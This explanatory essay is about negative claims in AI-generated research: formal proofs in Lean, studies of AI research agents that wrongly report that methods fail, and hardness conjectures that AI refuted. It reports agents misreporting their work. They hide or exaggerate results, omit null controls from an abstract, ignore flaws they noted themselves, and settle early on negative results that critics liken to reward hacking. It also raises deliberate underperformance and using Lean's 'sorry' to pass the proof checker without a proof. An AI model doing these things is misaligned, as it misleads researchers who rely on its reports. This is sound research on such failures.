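# Provable and Empirical Negative Claims in AI-Generated Research

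## What a negative claim says and what would settle it

A negative claim is a claim that something does not exist, cannot be done, has no effect or does not work. AI systems that do research now make many such claims. Some come with a proof that a computer can check, while others rest on a few experiments or on a search that may have covered the wrong places.

Negative claims can differ widely. An AI system might report that "no arithmetic circuit of this size computes the permanent" or that "we tried this training method and it does not help".

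The permanent is a number computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d it is ad + bc, which is the determinant from school algebra with the minus sign changed to a plus. For a bigger table, each way of picking one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the picked entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. An arithmetic circuit is a recipe that starts from the entries and some constants and only adds and multiplies, and it can reuse intermediate results. Its size is the number of operations. Every circuit either computes the permanent or doesn't, so the claim can be a theorem. It became one in November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP. According to Lance Fortnow's post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity, a circuit for an n-by-n table needs at least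 2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c, which outgrows every polynomial in n. Without the words "of this size" the claim would be false, because adding up all the products one by one is itself a circuit, though a gigantic one.

The training claim has no such definitions. "This training method" covers unlimited combinations of learning rate, model size, dataset and run length, and "help" could mean a higher score on one test or a lower cost across many. Nobody could begin a proof without knowing which of these meanings to use. The sentence also joins a report of a past event ("we tried it") to a generalisation about every future attempt ("it does not help"), and good evidence for the event is only weak evidence for the generalisation.

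This matters more now that AI systems make claims faster than experts can read them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, counted 372 major open problems among their subjects and expected the field to take a while to process them. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), cites OpenAI's figure of about three hours of model work per result and objects that the problems counted as solved on the day of release, before mathematicians could check the results. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, says most of the papers were hard to read even for experts.

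A reader can at least open a paper, even an unreadable one. *“Not found” is not “does not exist”*, an essay about AI agents that search files and messages, uses a small example to show how a negative result differs. If an agent reports a duplicate at line 240, its user can check that line. If it reports no duplicates, the user has no line to check, and a broken search gives the same report as a sound one.

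### Witnesses and universal claims

An existence claim has the form "there is an x with property P", or ∃x P(x). A single object with the property, called a witness, proves the claim. A witness might be a faster algorithm or a number that solves an equation. A universal claim has the form "every x has property P", or ∀x P(x), and no single object can prove it.

Most negative claims are equivalent to universal claims. Denying that any x has P means asserting that every x lacks it, so ¬∃x P(x) is equivalent to ∀x ¬P(x). The circuit claim, for example, means that every circuit of at most the stated size fails to compute the permanent. Testing a million such circuits would bring no one closer to a proof.

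Proving a negative claim requires an argument that covers every case at once. Friedman borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis, the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Bessis suggests trying to picture a line that meets the circle in three points, and the attempt fails in a way most people find convincing. Algebra can prove the claim. If we write each point on the line as a fixed starting point plus a distance t in a fixed direction, the condition that the point also lies on the circle is a quadratic equation in t, which has at most two solutions. The same argument applies to every line, so the proof doesn't need to examine lines individually.

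Refuting a universal claim takes only one counterexample, because ¬∀x P(x) is equivalent to the existence claim ∃x ¬P(x). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a good example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes down a version that carelessly lets the numbers be zero, which makes it false, because a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0. Anyone can confirm this in a second, whereas the correct version took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. A claim that a conjecture is false is the easiest kind of negative result to check when it comes with a counterexample.

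How easy a witness is to check depends on what it has to show. One example is the problem of finding how many colours are needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) recounts that for nearly 70 years mathematicians knew only that the answer lay between 4 and 7. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four colours with a network of 1,581 points, which Jaan Parts later cut to 509. Any valid four-colouring of the plane would also be a valid four-colouring of those points, and none exists, so a single finite object refutes the claim that four colours are enough. But to trust the refutation, a reader has to accept a universal claim about the network, that every one of the 4^1,581 ways to colour its points breaks the rule somewhere. That claim is finite and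 a computer can check it, but doing so is much harder than checking that 0 + 0 = 0.

In its October release, OpenAI ruled out five colours by proving that any valid five-colouring would imply the existence of a better-behaved one, called a "weak measurable" colouring, and then proving that no such colouring exists. The proof works like the line-and-circle argument, but on a much harder problem. Gasarch had assumed that OpenAI had instead found a larger network through a clever search.

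### Kinds of negative result

An impossibility theorem states that no method of a defined kind can do a given task, however long it runs. One example concerns trisecting an angle with ruler and compass. Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), relays a point from a book by David Richeson that people "knew" for a long time that this was impossible, but had no proof and no notion of what such a proof would look like. They first needed a definition of what a ruler and compass can produce. Once mathematicians could describe all of it as the result of arithmetic and square roots, they could show that trisecting a 60-degree angle needs a number outside that set.

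A lower bound is a claim that a task, though possible, takes at least a certain amount of computation. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^ω steps, and people have spent decades lowering the exponent ω. In August 2026 the record was 2.37117, which Gasarch thought too ugly to be the true answer. In October OpenAI reached 2.25, which he thought pretty enough to be. He planned to start suspecting that 2.25 was optimal if 23 or 35 days passed without an improvement, which he considered "a long time" given current AI. It had not occurred to him that anyone would prove it, but in late November OpenAI did, for computation by arithmetic circuits. A month without progress would have shown only that the people and machines working on the problem had not found a lower exponent, whereas the proof rules one out within that model of computation.

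Other proofs show that no counterexample exists. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem does this for all positive whole numbers. Often mathematicians can prove a claim only up to some limit. For example, a number is powerful if the square of every prime that divides it also divides it. Both 8 and 9 are powerful, and the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh conjecture is that three consecutive numbers are never all powerful. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) proves this for numbers below a hundred trillion. Three consecutive powerful numbers above that limit would disprove the conjecture without contradicting this result.

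An experimental report of failure, or of no effect, is based on measurements instead of a derivation. Refuting it is also less conclusive than refuting a mathematical claim. The zeros conclusively refute the careless Fermat statement, but if a supposedly useless method gains half a point in one training run, that may just be luck, so the counterexample needs evidence that the gain is real.

### Three readings of "approach A fails"

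Most experimental reports of failure contain some version of the sentence "approach A fails". Suppose A is a training schedule that gives a language model easy examples before hard ones. The sentence could mean at least three things.

It could be a single-run claim, meaning that one specified run gave one specified result. For example, this code, on this dataset, with this random seed (the number that fixes a run's chance choices), scored 61.2% with the schedule and 61.5% without it. The evidence is the code, the data, the seed and the log, and ideally a second person who reruns everything and gets the same figures. AI research systems often don't provide even this much. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 such systems and found that 83% release their code but only 38% release the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A reproducible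 run can still contain a bug in the part that sorts the examples, in which case the single-run claim is true but is no evidence about A.

A negative claim can be bounded, meaning that nothing in a precisely defined set succeeds. For example, a paper might claim that none of the sixty combinations of four learning rates, five ways of ranking the examples and three model sizes raises the score by more than one point. The evidence needed is all sixty results, with enough repeats of each to tell one point from noise. The essay on "not found" gives a smaller example without noise, in which no message among four stored ones matches a search for the word "alpha" in a given channel on January 3. Searching all four settles the claim for those messages only, provided that the same filters return a message known to match them.

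The defined set can also be infinite, in which case no list of results can cover it and the evidence has to be a proof. Gasarch mentions a famous case from work on P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Many proof techniques would still work if every program could consult an "oracle", an imaginary subroutine that answers certain questions in one step. But P equals NP with some oracles and not with others, so no technique of this kind can settle the original question. Authors often remark informally that their methods can't prove anything further, and the oracle result shows that such a remark can be turned into a proven claim once somebody has defined the methods.

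A negative claim can also be open-ended, meaning that it rules out every method of a loosely described kind. An example is the claim, made without qualification, that starting with easy examples doesn't help language models. No experiment or proof can fully establish such a claim, because nobody has defined which methods it covers. Repeated failures can still be a good reason to stop trying, especially if several competent groups failed in different ways and under conditions where a success would have been detected. One solid success would overturn the claim. A researcher can replace the open-ended claim with a bounded one and acknowledge that the new claim is narrower.

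Readers easily mistake a negative result from a single run for an open-ended negative claim, because both are worded the same way. Fortnow notes that in OpenAI's October release, the AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given. For the rest, we know only that one system with a finite budget found no solution, and no mathematician would conclude from this that none exists. The same inference is more tempting when the claim is about a training method and the reader has no time to rerun the experiments.

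### What a proof checker does

If a claim is precise enough to prove, a program called a proof checker can check the proof. The proof is written in a formal language, and the program tests every step against a fixed set of logical rules. The most popular proof checker among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), Lean's shared library, mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems, any of which a new proof can cite.

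Work in Lean starts from a formal statement, which is the theorem written in Lean's language. A formal statement can be well formed and still be false. Lean compiles Buzzard's careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, but will not compile a proof of it.

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) gives a two-step proof that if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1. The first step cites a library fact to get a ≤ c from the two assumptions, and the second cites another to get a ≤ c + 1. People and AI systems write such steps as commands called tactics. Lean converts the tactics into a single explicit object, the proof term. A small core program called the kernel receives and checks only this term, not the tactics.

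This arrangement lets people trust an enormous proof by trusting a small program. The rest of Lean can have bugs, and an AI can find its tactics by any means, because the kernel rejects invalid proofs, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains. Anyone who doubts the kernel can export the proof and run independently written checkers on it, which is de Moura's (2025) answer to whether Lean deserves trust. Size is then much less of an obstacle. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. Anthropic's AI-written formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines.

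In Lean, a proof of a negative claim is an object that a machine can check line by line, whereas a bare "none exists" gives a reader nothing to examine. Lean defines "not A" as "if A then a contradiction", and a proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof that no small circuit computes the permanent is therefore a function that takes any circuit, together with a supposed proof that the circuit is small and computes the permanent, and returns a contradiction.

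Every proof starts from axioms, and Lean has three standard ones. Roughly, these are that statements that imply each other are equal, that one may pick an element from any non-empty collection, and that things declared equivalent become equal once grouped together. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those inherited from earlier results. For the theorem on powerful numbers, the list contains exactly these three.

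The list of axioms is worth printing because of a placeholder named "sorry". A mathematician who wants to sketch the main argument first can write "sorry" where a proof should go, and Lean will assume the missing piece. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) explains that Lean implements the placeholder as an axiom from which any statement follows, and that the kernel accepts it like any other axiom. An AI system told to prove a hard lower bound could therefore write "sorry" instead of a proof, and the kernel would accept it. Lean's editor doesn't show its tick marks for a theorem that uses "sorry" directly, but it does show them if the placeholder is only in a result that the theorem relies on. The list of axioms includes the placeholder in both cases.

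*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) stresses that the kernel checks proofs, not statements. A person still has to judge whether the formal statement means the same thing as the paper's English sentence. For the training claim, there would be no formal statement to judge until someone specified which methods and models the claim covers and how much improvement it refers to.

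## How AI research agents come to report failure

An AI research agent is a language model connected to software that lets it search the web, run code and save files. Given a question, it chooses a hypothesis, writes code, tunes the method, runs experiments and analyses the numbers. It then writes a report, which may include a claim like "we tried this training method and it does not help". A mistake at any of these steps can lead to a false negative, which is a report that something fails when it works.

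Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected many such mistakes in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They built 100 research tasks from published papers. Each task described what researchers knew before the paper and what still puzzled them, but not what the paper concluded. Eight combinations of model and software tried every task once, which gave 800 runs of about 92 steps each. Another AI agent then checked each run's code, logs, data and report for 45 kinds of failure. On 50 runs that human experts had also labelled, its agreement with them was good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, are no longer the strongest, so the frequencies may be out of date. The individual cases are still useful because the agent's verdict can be compared with a published answer.

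### The hypothesis and the code

An agent can make failure nearly certain before it runs anything. In one of the 800 runs, the agent tested whether a model benefits from a mechanism that lets text and a second kind of data inform each other. It generated its own dataset, using a formula that capped how much the text could matter. The mechanism didn't help, and the agent declared the idea refuted. It had already raised the possibility, in its own review section, that no model could have gained much from combining the two sources in that dataset, but it left the conclusion unchanged.

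*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a milder case. Fujimura let an agent pick its own questions and reported all five runs of the series, whatever the results. In run 014, the agent studied satellite embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a year of satellite data for each patch of land. It tested whether certain corrections to them made it easier to spot gains and losses of tree cover within one year, and found no consistent difference. An AI reviewer that reran the study pointed out that there was little for the corrections to correct, so the design made the null effect largely predictable. The negative claim is true of this single run, and becomes a false negative only if someone reads it as "these corrections don't help" and drops them in a setting with larger errors to remove.

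Bugs are a more obvious cause. Another agent in the 800 runs simulated a battery to test a published way of diagnosing wear from the battery's voltage. It calculated that one kind of wear, the loss of material at the negative electrode, would have to reach 122% before it showed in the voltage. A loss above 100% is impossible, but the agent gave a physical explanation for the figure and presented it as a "critical finding" against the original paper. A unit error had made the signal ten times too small. Without it, the threshold would be about 12%.

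An agent can blame a method for failing even when the results clearly point to a bug in the agent's own code. One agent rebuilt tauFisher, a published method that works out the time of day from gene activity, and tested it on artificial data. The rebuilt version answered about 11.5 hours for every input. It was right to within two hours 16.7% of the time, the same as random guessing, because two hours either side covers 4 of the 24 hours. A program that gives the same answer for every input is almost certainly broken, but the agent concluded that the method depends on special features of biological data that the artificial data lacked.

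Sometimes an agent blames a method for a problem with the machine running it. An agent working on image restoration found that SwinIR, a strong existing model, took 73 seconds to process one small image and then hung. It concluded that models of this type were broken or impractically slow on its graphics chip. The agent had caused the problem itself by killing earlier jobs, which left remnants that blocked the chip. It worked this out and wrote in its log that SwinIR might work now, but then returned to its first explanation and submitted a weaker model, which fell short of the best published result.

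### Tuning, compute and measurement

Even when the code works, a good method with bad settings can look useless. This happens most easily to a method the agent is not promoting. In one forecasting task, an agent compared a model built from decision trees with an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences. The tree model had an average error of 5.95% and the LSTM 48.79%, and the agent concluded that deep sequence models are unnecessary. But the agent had given only the tree model recent values of the quantity being forecast. In the agent's own analysis, the value from one hour earlier was the most informative input.

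In a similar run, an agent's LSTM for predicting the load of heating and cooling systems explained less than 8% of the variation in the data, although the agent noted that over 60% is typical. The agent still opened its abstract by reporting that a simpler model had beaten the LSTM by 22.4%. A claim that method A beats method B is also a negative claim about B, so readers should ask how much effort went into B.

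Relying on a first attempt is especially risky for negative claims. An agent has its result if the attempt succeeds, but a failure is evidence about one choice of settings and says very little about the method.

Too little compute can have the same effect as bad tuning. One agent tried to reproduce a system that tells a robot how to grasp objects in a bin. It had only an ordinary processor to train on, so it shrank the images from 4056 × 3040 to 64 × 64 pixels, about 3,000 times fewer, and trained for 12 passes through the data instead of the original 139. Its version succeeded on none of 50 test bins, while the original paper reported success rates of 82–91%. The agent listed these differences in setup but still called the hypothesis "falsified in its strong form". Its results supported only the undisputed conclusion that the method fails at this tiny scale.

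An experiment also needs a measure that would respond if the method worked. An experiment's *power* is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. In one run, an agent calculated that an experimental design had a power of only 23% and called this calculation the most publishable part of its paper. The calculation contained an error, and the usual formula gives 8–14%. The design would therefore miss a real effect roughly nine times out of ten, so "we found no effect" would be the expected result whether or not the effect exists.

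Test data can be too hard as well as too scarce. An agent studying how to detect when a gripped object slips reported that no model exceeded 85% accuracy on its artificial data. Accuracy had reached 100% on an earlier version of the data, before the agent made the slips smaller and the noise stronger. The agent considered whether the data might now be harder than reality and called this "plausible", but dismissed it with arguments that didn't address the point.

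Finally, a model might simply try less hard than it could, and its report of failure would look the same.

### Stopping early

Agents also give up too soon. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two finished papers that were not yet public, so that it could not look up the answers. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 of model usage and a separate budget for graphics chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results as if for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and rejected both. The agents had started from reasonable hypotheses but quickly dropped them after underpowered tests on small datasets.

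One question was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when a model becomes less accurate on new data for which nobody knows the correct answers yet. The agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model offer no advantage for this. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called this "proof by example", because a few failed signals don't rule out all others. The agent's final self-review had made almost the same objection. But Nguyen also wrote that, from experience, the signals the agent had tried do fail. So the agent was probably right about those signals, but it had no support for its claim about internal signals in general.

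The second negative claim in the agent's paper is that an alarm cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and answers if the distribution of inputs stays the same. This claim has a short proof. The alarm receives only the inputs of the new data, and their distribution is the same whether or not the relation has changed, so any alarm must go off equally often in both cases. No comparable argument covers every signal that one could read from a model's internals.

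The other agent studied whether changing a language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can adjust its personality traits separately. It planned about 42 hours of exploration with three methods but settled on one after five hours. It hoped to show that trained traits carry over to behaviour it hadn't trained, but dropped this after an early test found nothing. It then spent a good deal of compute confirming the negative result on larger models and a second model family. David Africa, who co-wrote the original study, thought the agent failed to produce harmful behaviour, which is hard to elicit anyway, largely because its training texts were small and poorly justified. If so, the extra runs added little, because they repeated a test that couldn't detect the effect in any model.

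Both agents had resources to spare and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm task with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in its maker's own software. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, but again ran underpowered experiments and reported a negative finding. Two questions and a handful of runs are too few to show how common this behavior is. The study's design may also have encouraged it, because the agents had to submit a paper and had no option to report that they had nothing worth publishing.

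*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the agents' code and logs and found no significant cases of it. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to cherry-pick. To the team's surprise, the agents started with marketable claims but gave them up in favour of negative results. Some collaborators argued that settling early on a negative result is itself similar to reward hacking. The lead authors replied that their definition covers only a paper that tricks the reviewer into giving a high score to an attractive but unsupported result.

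That definition excludes dull negative results from the start, so it can't settle the matter. The critics have a point, because a negative-result paper was probably the easiest thing to produce that would count as a finished paper. When the AI reviews attacked the substance of a draft, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of running better experiments. But settling on a negative result didn't earn them a high score. Their own reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents admitted this when they handed in their work. One could test the critics' reading by letting some agents submit an unfinished log without penalty and seeing whether fewer of them settle on a negative result. The evidence matters more to a reader than the label, and it is equally weak whether the agent was gaming its instructions or had run out of ideas.

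### Analysis and write-up

Agents also make the opposite mistake and hide their failures. Fei and colleagues found exaggerated findings or concealed negative results in 78% of their runs, and the pattern was among the ten most common for every model, including Claude Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues, however, observed candour in the same model, perhaps because their agents faced repeated critical reviews and had instructions to double-check the work of their helper agents. A collection of agents' papers will leave out some real failures and include some false ones.

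The last run in Fujimura's series, number 018, shows how an agent can leave out a null result that it has already measured. The agent was testing whether satellite embeddings help match wetlands with similar water conditions, beyond what maps of terrain and surface water already offer. It had planned null controls, such as shuffling the embeddings to remove any information about the place. The shuffled embeddings changed the result as much as the real ones did. Before seeing any results, the agent had also written a rule for how to qualify its claim in such a case. In its draft abstract, it ignored both the controls and the rule and presented the improvement as real.

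The AI reviewer caught this, and the agent rewrote its main result to say that an improvement due to the embeddings "was not established". This wording is right because the controls had removed the evidence that the embeddings help but hadn't shown that they are useless. To show that, the agent would have needed an upper bound on any benefit it had missed.

A report can also differ from the logs by accident. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) looked at papers that nine AI agents had written on fifteen open problems in computational and physical science. They checked 211 reported results by hand against the agents' files, and 158 came from the correct source. Of the other 53, 47 were real numbers from the wrong experiment, metric or run. In one case the agent credited its proposed method with a score that belonged to the baseline, the standard method it was supposed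 to beat. Other agents reported a standard deviation as an average, or one run's result as the average of three.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues didn't count negative claims separately, but such a mix-up can easily produce one. If the baseline's score ends up in the new method's row, the table shows no difference between them. Mismatches between the described and the actual method are just as dangerous. The benchmark's official AI judge found papers that described an "identical schedule" for conditions whose logs showed different schedules, and a paper that described a model term which the final simulation never applied. If that paper reports that the term made no difference, the claim is unsupported because the term was never tested.

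Searching an agent's files for a reported number misses most of these errors, because the number is usually there. In the labelled samples, such a search accepted 87–95% of the unsupported claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the files. It also tries ten slightly different values, such as 0.4573 in place of 0.4583, and certifies the original only if it fits its surroundings better than all of them. People confirmed 78 of the 85 claims it certified.

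The checker's failure to certify a claim doesn't prove that the claim is unsupported, though, because "the checker found no support" is itself a negative claim from an incomplete search. In a held-out sample, 19 of the 31 claims it failed to certify turned out to be properly supported.

### AI-written negative results that passed review

Some papers of this kind have passed peer review. In 2025 the company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its system The AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", welcomes negative results. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed in advance. That paper reported that an extra training penalty, meant to help neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways, brought no clear improvement. At the time it was news that an AI system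 could write an acceptable paper. Fujimura notes that people had picked the most promising outputs for submission.

A second case comes from Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet*, describe four attempts to have a chain of AI agents produce a machine-learning paper. Three broke down during implementation or evaluation. The fourth tested whether semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning, could detect prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. It detected them poorly. The resulting paper explained why, and it passed both AI and human review.

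Acceptance at a conference is limited evidence that a negative result is sound, because reviewers mostly work from the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues point out that NeurIPS asks its reviewers to examine the core arguments but not to verify every line. When the conference had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A reviewer can at least ask whether the gain reported in a positive result is large and plausible. Judging a negative result mainly requires knowing whether the method was given a fair chance, and the evidence for that is often in the code, tuning history and logs, which a reviewer who has only the manuscript doesn't see.

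Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, measured how AI reviewers' scores change when the reviewers can inspect a paper's code and logs. They had three agents write 117 papers on 13 computer science topics. An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave the papers from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an average of 5.45 out of 10. The same reviewer gave human papers rejected by ICLR 2025 an average of 5.34, and accepted ones 5.59. Zhang and colleagues checked its reviews by hand and found that it rewarded honest-looking negative results without verifying the experiments behind them. When AI reviewers also inspected the code and logs, average scores fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points, depending on the agent. None of the 117 papers reached the standard of a top conference.

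In these papers, an agent could report its results honestly and still run weak experiments. OpenAI's agent Codex wrote mostly empirical studies, often with words like "negative", "controlled" and "pilot" in their titles. Its reported numbers contradicted its files in only 5% of papers, compared with 77% for Kimi Code, the agent of the Chinese company Moonshot. But many of Codex's experiments were underpowered, with one small dataset and one model, so a paper could match its logs and still report a false negative. Zhang and colleagues repeated the more demanding topics on better hardware and concluded that compute was not the bottleneck.

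Fujimura's reviewer went further than most and reran every draft from the saved records. The reported numbers matched in all five runs. The main problems it found were in the interpretation of results, including a null effect in run 014 that the design had made likely. So rerunning the code confirms a single-run claim but doesn't show whether the experiment could have produced a different result.

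### Records of failed attempts

Most failed attempts never become papers. If agents kept them in a shared memory, others could avoid repeating them. Zhang and colleagues describe an early system of this kind, AgentRxiv, a server where groups of agents upload their reports and retrieve those of others, so that later runs can build on earlier ones. Without a shared memory, agents can repeat each other's ideas. In Fujimura's development runs, two consecutive runs of the same model, neither with access to the other, produced seven pairs of matching research ideas.

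However, a memory can mislead later agents if its entries are wrong. Suppose the agent from the image-restoration task had saved the line "SwinIR is broken on this chip". Every agent that read it would have avoided a strong model because of a problem that no longer existed. A more useful entry would have listed the running times and the jobs the agent had killed, and noted that it never retried the model after clearing the chip. The next agent could then have retried it in a few minutes.

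The robot-grasping run is a better example because the agent recorded how its version differed from the original in image size, training length, data and model size. Someone with more compute can see what to change if the memory includes this list and not just the verdict "falsified".

These cases suggest what a reusable record of failure should contain. It needs the exact code, data, settings and random seeds, so that others know which variant failed. It also needs the number of settings tried and the compute used on each, since a method that failed once with default settings is worth trying again, while one that failed in two hundred varied trials may not be. It should include individual results, because an average doesn't show whether all runs failed or a few succeeded. The most useful item is evidence that the setup could have detected a success, such as a known method that worked in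 it. The record should also give the reason for stopping, because running out of budget and seeing every variant get worse justify different next steps.

Fujimura's system already saves much of this. The agent commits its plans before running the experiments, can add to its records but not rewrite them, and lists the evidence for each claim. A single command regenerates the reported numbers. The early plans were useful in run 018 because they contained the rule that had not been followed in the draft abstract.

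Good notes also matter within a single project. In the alarm study, a software fault forced 14 restarts, and each time the agent lost its context and had to continue from its project files and a short summary. But notes only help if the agent can learn from them. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times and wrote down lessons as they went, but didn't get any better.

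### The missing error rate

None of these studies measured how often agents wrongly report failure. Fei and colleagues came closest by counting several faults that can lead to a false negative.

| Fault | Runs affected, out of 800 |
|---|---|
| Mistaking a system fault for a failure of the method | 51 (6%) |
| Badly underestimating the time or compute needed | 79 (10%) |
| Giving up at the first difficulty | 129 (16%) |
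| Accepting its own outputs without question | 315 (39%) |
| Weak or missing comparisons | 374 (47%) |
| Presenting a bug or noise as a finding | 419 (52%) |
| Noting contrary evidence, then ignoring it | 486 (61%) |

These figures can't be added up or read as false-negative rates. Many runs had several faults, and the same fault can equally lead an agent to claim a success. For example, it may present noise as a breakthrough. The other studies don't separate claims of success from claims of failure either. Zhang and colleagues counted fabricated results and mismatches with the logs, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues counted misplaced numbers. The emphasis on invented successes is understandable, since they can mislead people who build on them, whereas a good idea that an agent has wrongly dismissed usually gets no further attention.

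Researchers could measure the rate by giving agents methods that are known to work, without telling them so, and counting how often they report failure. The tasks of Fei and colleagues are nearly suitable, because each comes with a published answer that the agent doesn't see. Researchers would still have to pick out the tasks with a positive answer, sort the agents' contrary conclusions by cause, and allow for published results that are wrong. The rate would also depend heavily on the budget, as the grasping example shows.

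A reader of a negative report can start with the agent's own review section. In 82.5% of the runs that Fei and colleagues examined, the agent identified a serious flaw in its work and submitted it unfixed. Only 3 of the 800 runs contained an invented flaw, and even those were borderline. So when an agent writes that its null result may be an artefact of its own data, it is probably right, even if it claims in the abstract that the method failed.

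## What a failed search is worth as evidence

One agent giving up on a method after a few hours is weak evidence about the method. Decades of failure by many skilled people look like much stronger evidence, and computer scientists have long relied on such failures to support hardness conjectures. These are unproved claims that no algorithm solves a given problem faster than a stated rate. In October 2026, AI refuted three of the best-known hardness conjectures, so they are a good test of how much a failed search is worth.

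### Three conjectures and why people believed them

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. Trying every triple takes about n³ steps, and the standard method takes about n². *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) recounts that decades of research had improved on n² only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. The 3SUM conjecture was that no algorithm solves the problem in n^(2−ε) steps for any positive ε.

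All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points. Textbook algorithms take about n³ steps. Many papers had improved on this only by slow-growing factors, and researchers conjectured that no algorithm takes n^(3−ε) steps for any constant ε > 0.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n on/off switches can be set to obey every rule in a list. Each rule mentions at most three switches, such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 7 is off, or switch 9 is off". Trying all the settings takes about 2^n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, so the time always grows exponentially with n. People had found algorithms with smaller values of c, but none that avoided exponential growth.

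About two years before the refutations, Gasarch wrote a note explaining why he believed these conjectures. He published it, though it was outdated, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The note first gives two reasons for the more famous belief that P differs from NP. One is that many people have looked for a fast algorithm for satisfiability problems like 3-SAT and failed. He doesn't consider this mathematical evidence, but he thinks it is worth noting. The other, which he finds more compelling, is that a fast algorithm for satisfiability would make thousands of apparently unrelated problems easy at once. This follows from the Cook–Levin theorem, which provides a reduction to satisfiability from every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can quickly check. A reduction converts any instance of one problem into an instance of another,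 so a fast algorithm for the second also solves the first.

Gasarch had no such theorem for 3SUM, APSP or ETH, and doubted that one was possible. For 3SUM, he had a group of 15 to 20 problems with reductions in both directions, so either all of them have algorithms faster than n² or none do. A failure to beat n² on any one of them is therefore evidence about the whole group. But this evidence still consists of failed attempts, mostly by people with similar training.

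Reductions can also extend a success to other problems. Both 3SUM and APSP reduce to a problem about finding triangles in sparse networks, which many specialists regarded as one of the most reliably hard problems in the area, according to Alman and Vassilevska Williams. A fast algorithm for the triangle problem would therefore give fast algorithms for 3SUM and APSP.

### What AI found

Anthropic's model Claude found an algorithm for a lopsided version of the triangle problem, in which one of three groups of points is much smaller than the other two. With slight changes, the known reductions could use this version too. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the algorithm, and Claude checked the main results in Lean. On October 26, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a faster algorithm for 3-SAT.

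| Problem | Long-standing rate | New rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | n² | n^1.9992 |
| All-pairs shortest paths | n³ | n^2.9995 |
| 3-SAT | 2^(cn) for some fixed c | 2^(C·n·log log n/√(log n)) for some fixed C |
| Multiplying two n-bit numbers | n log n | n·(log n)^(1−κ), with κ = 2^−82 |

OpenAI's Lean proof for 3-SAT proves a slightly weaker bound than the one in its paper. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), the formal statement has (log log n)² where the paper has log log n. The weaker bound still refutes ETH, because (log log n)²/√(log n) also shrinks towards zero as n grows.

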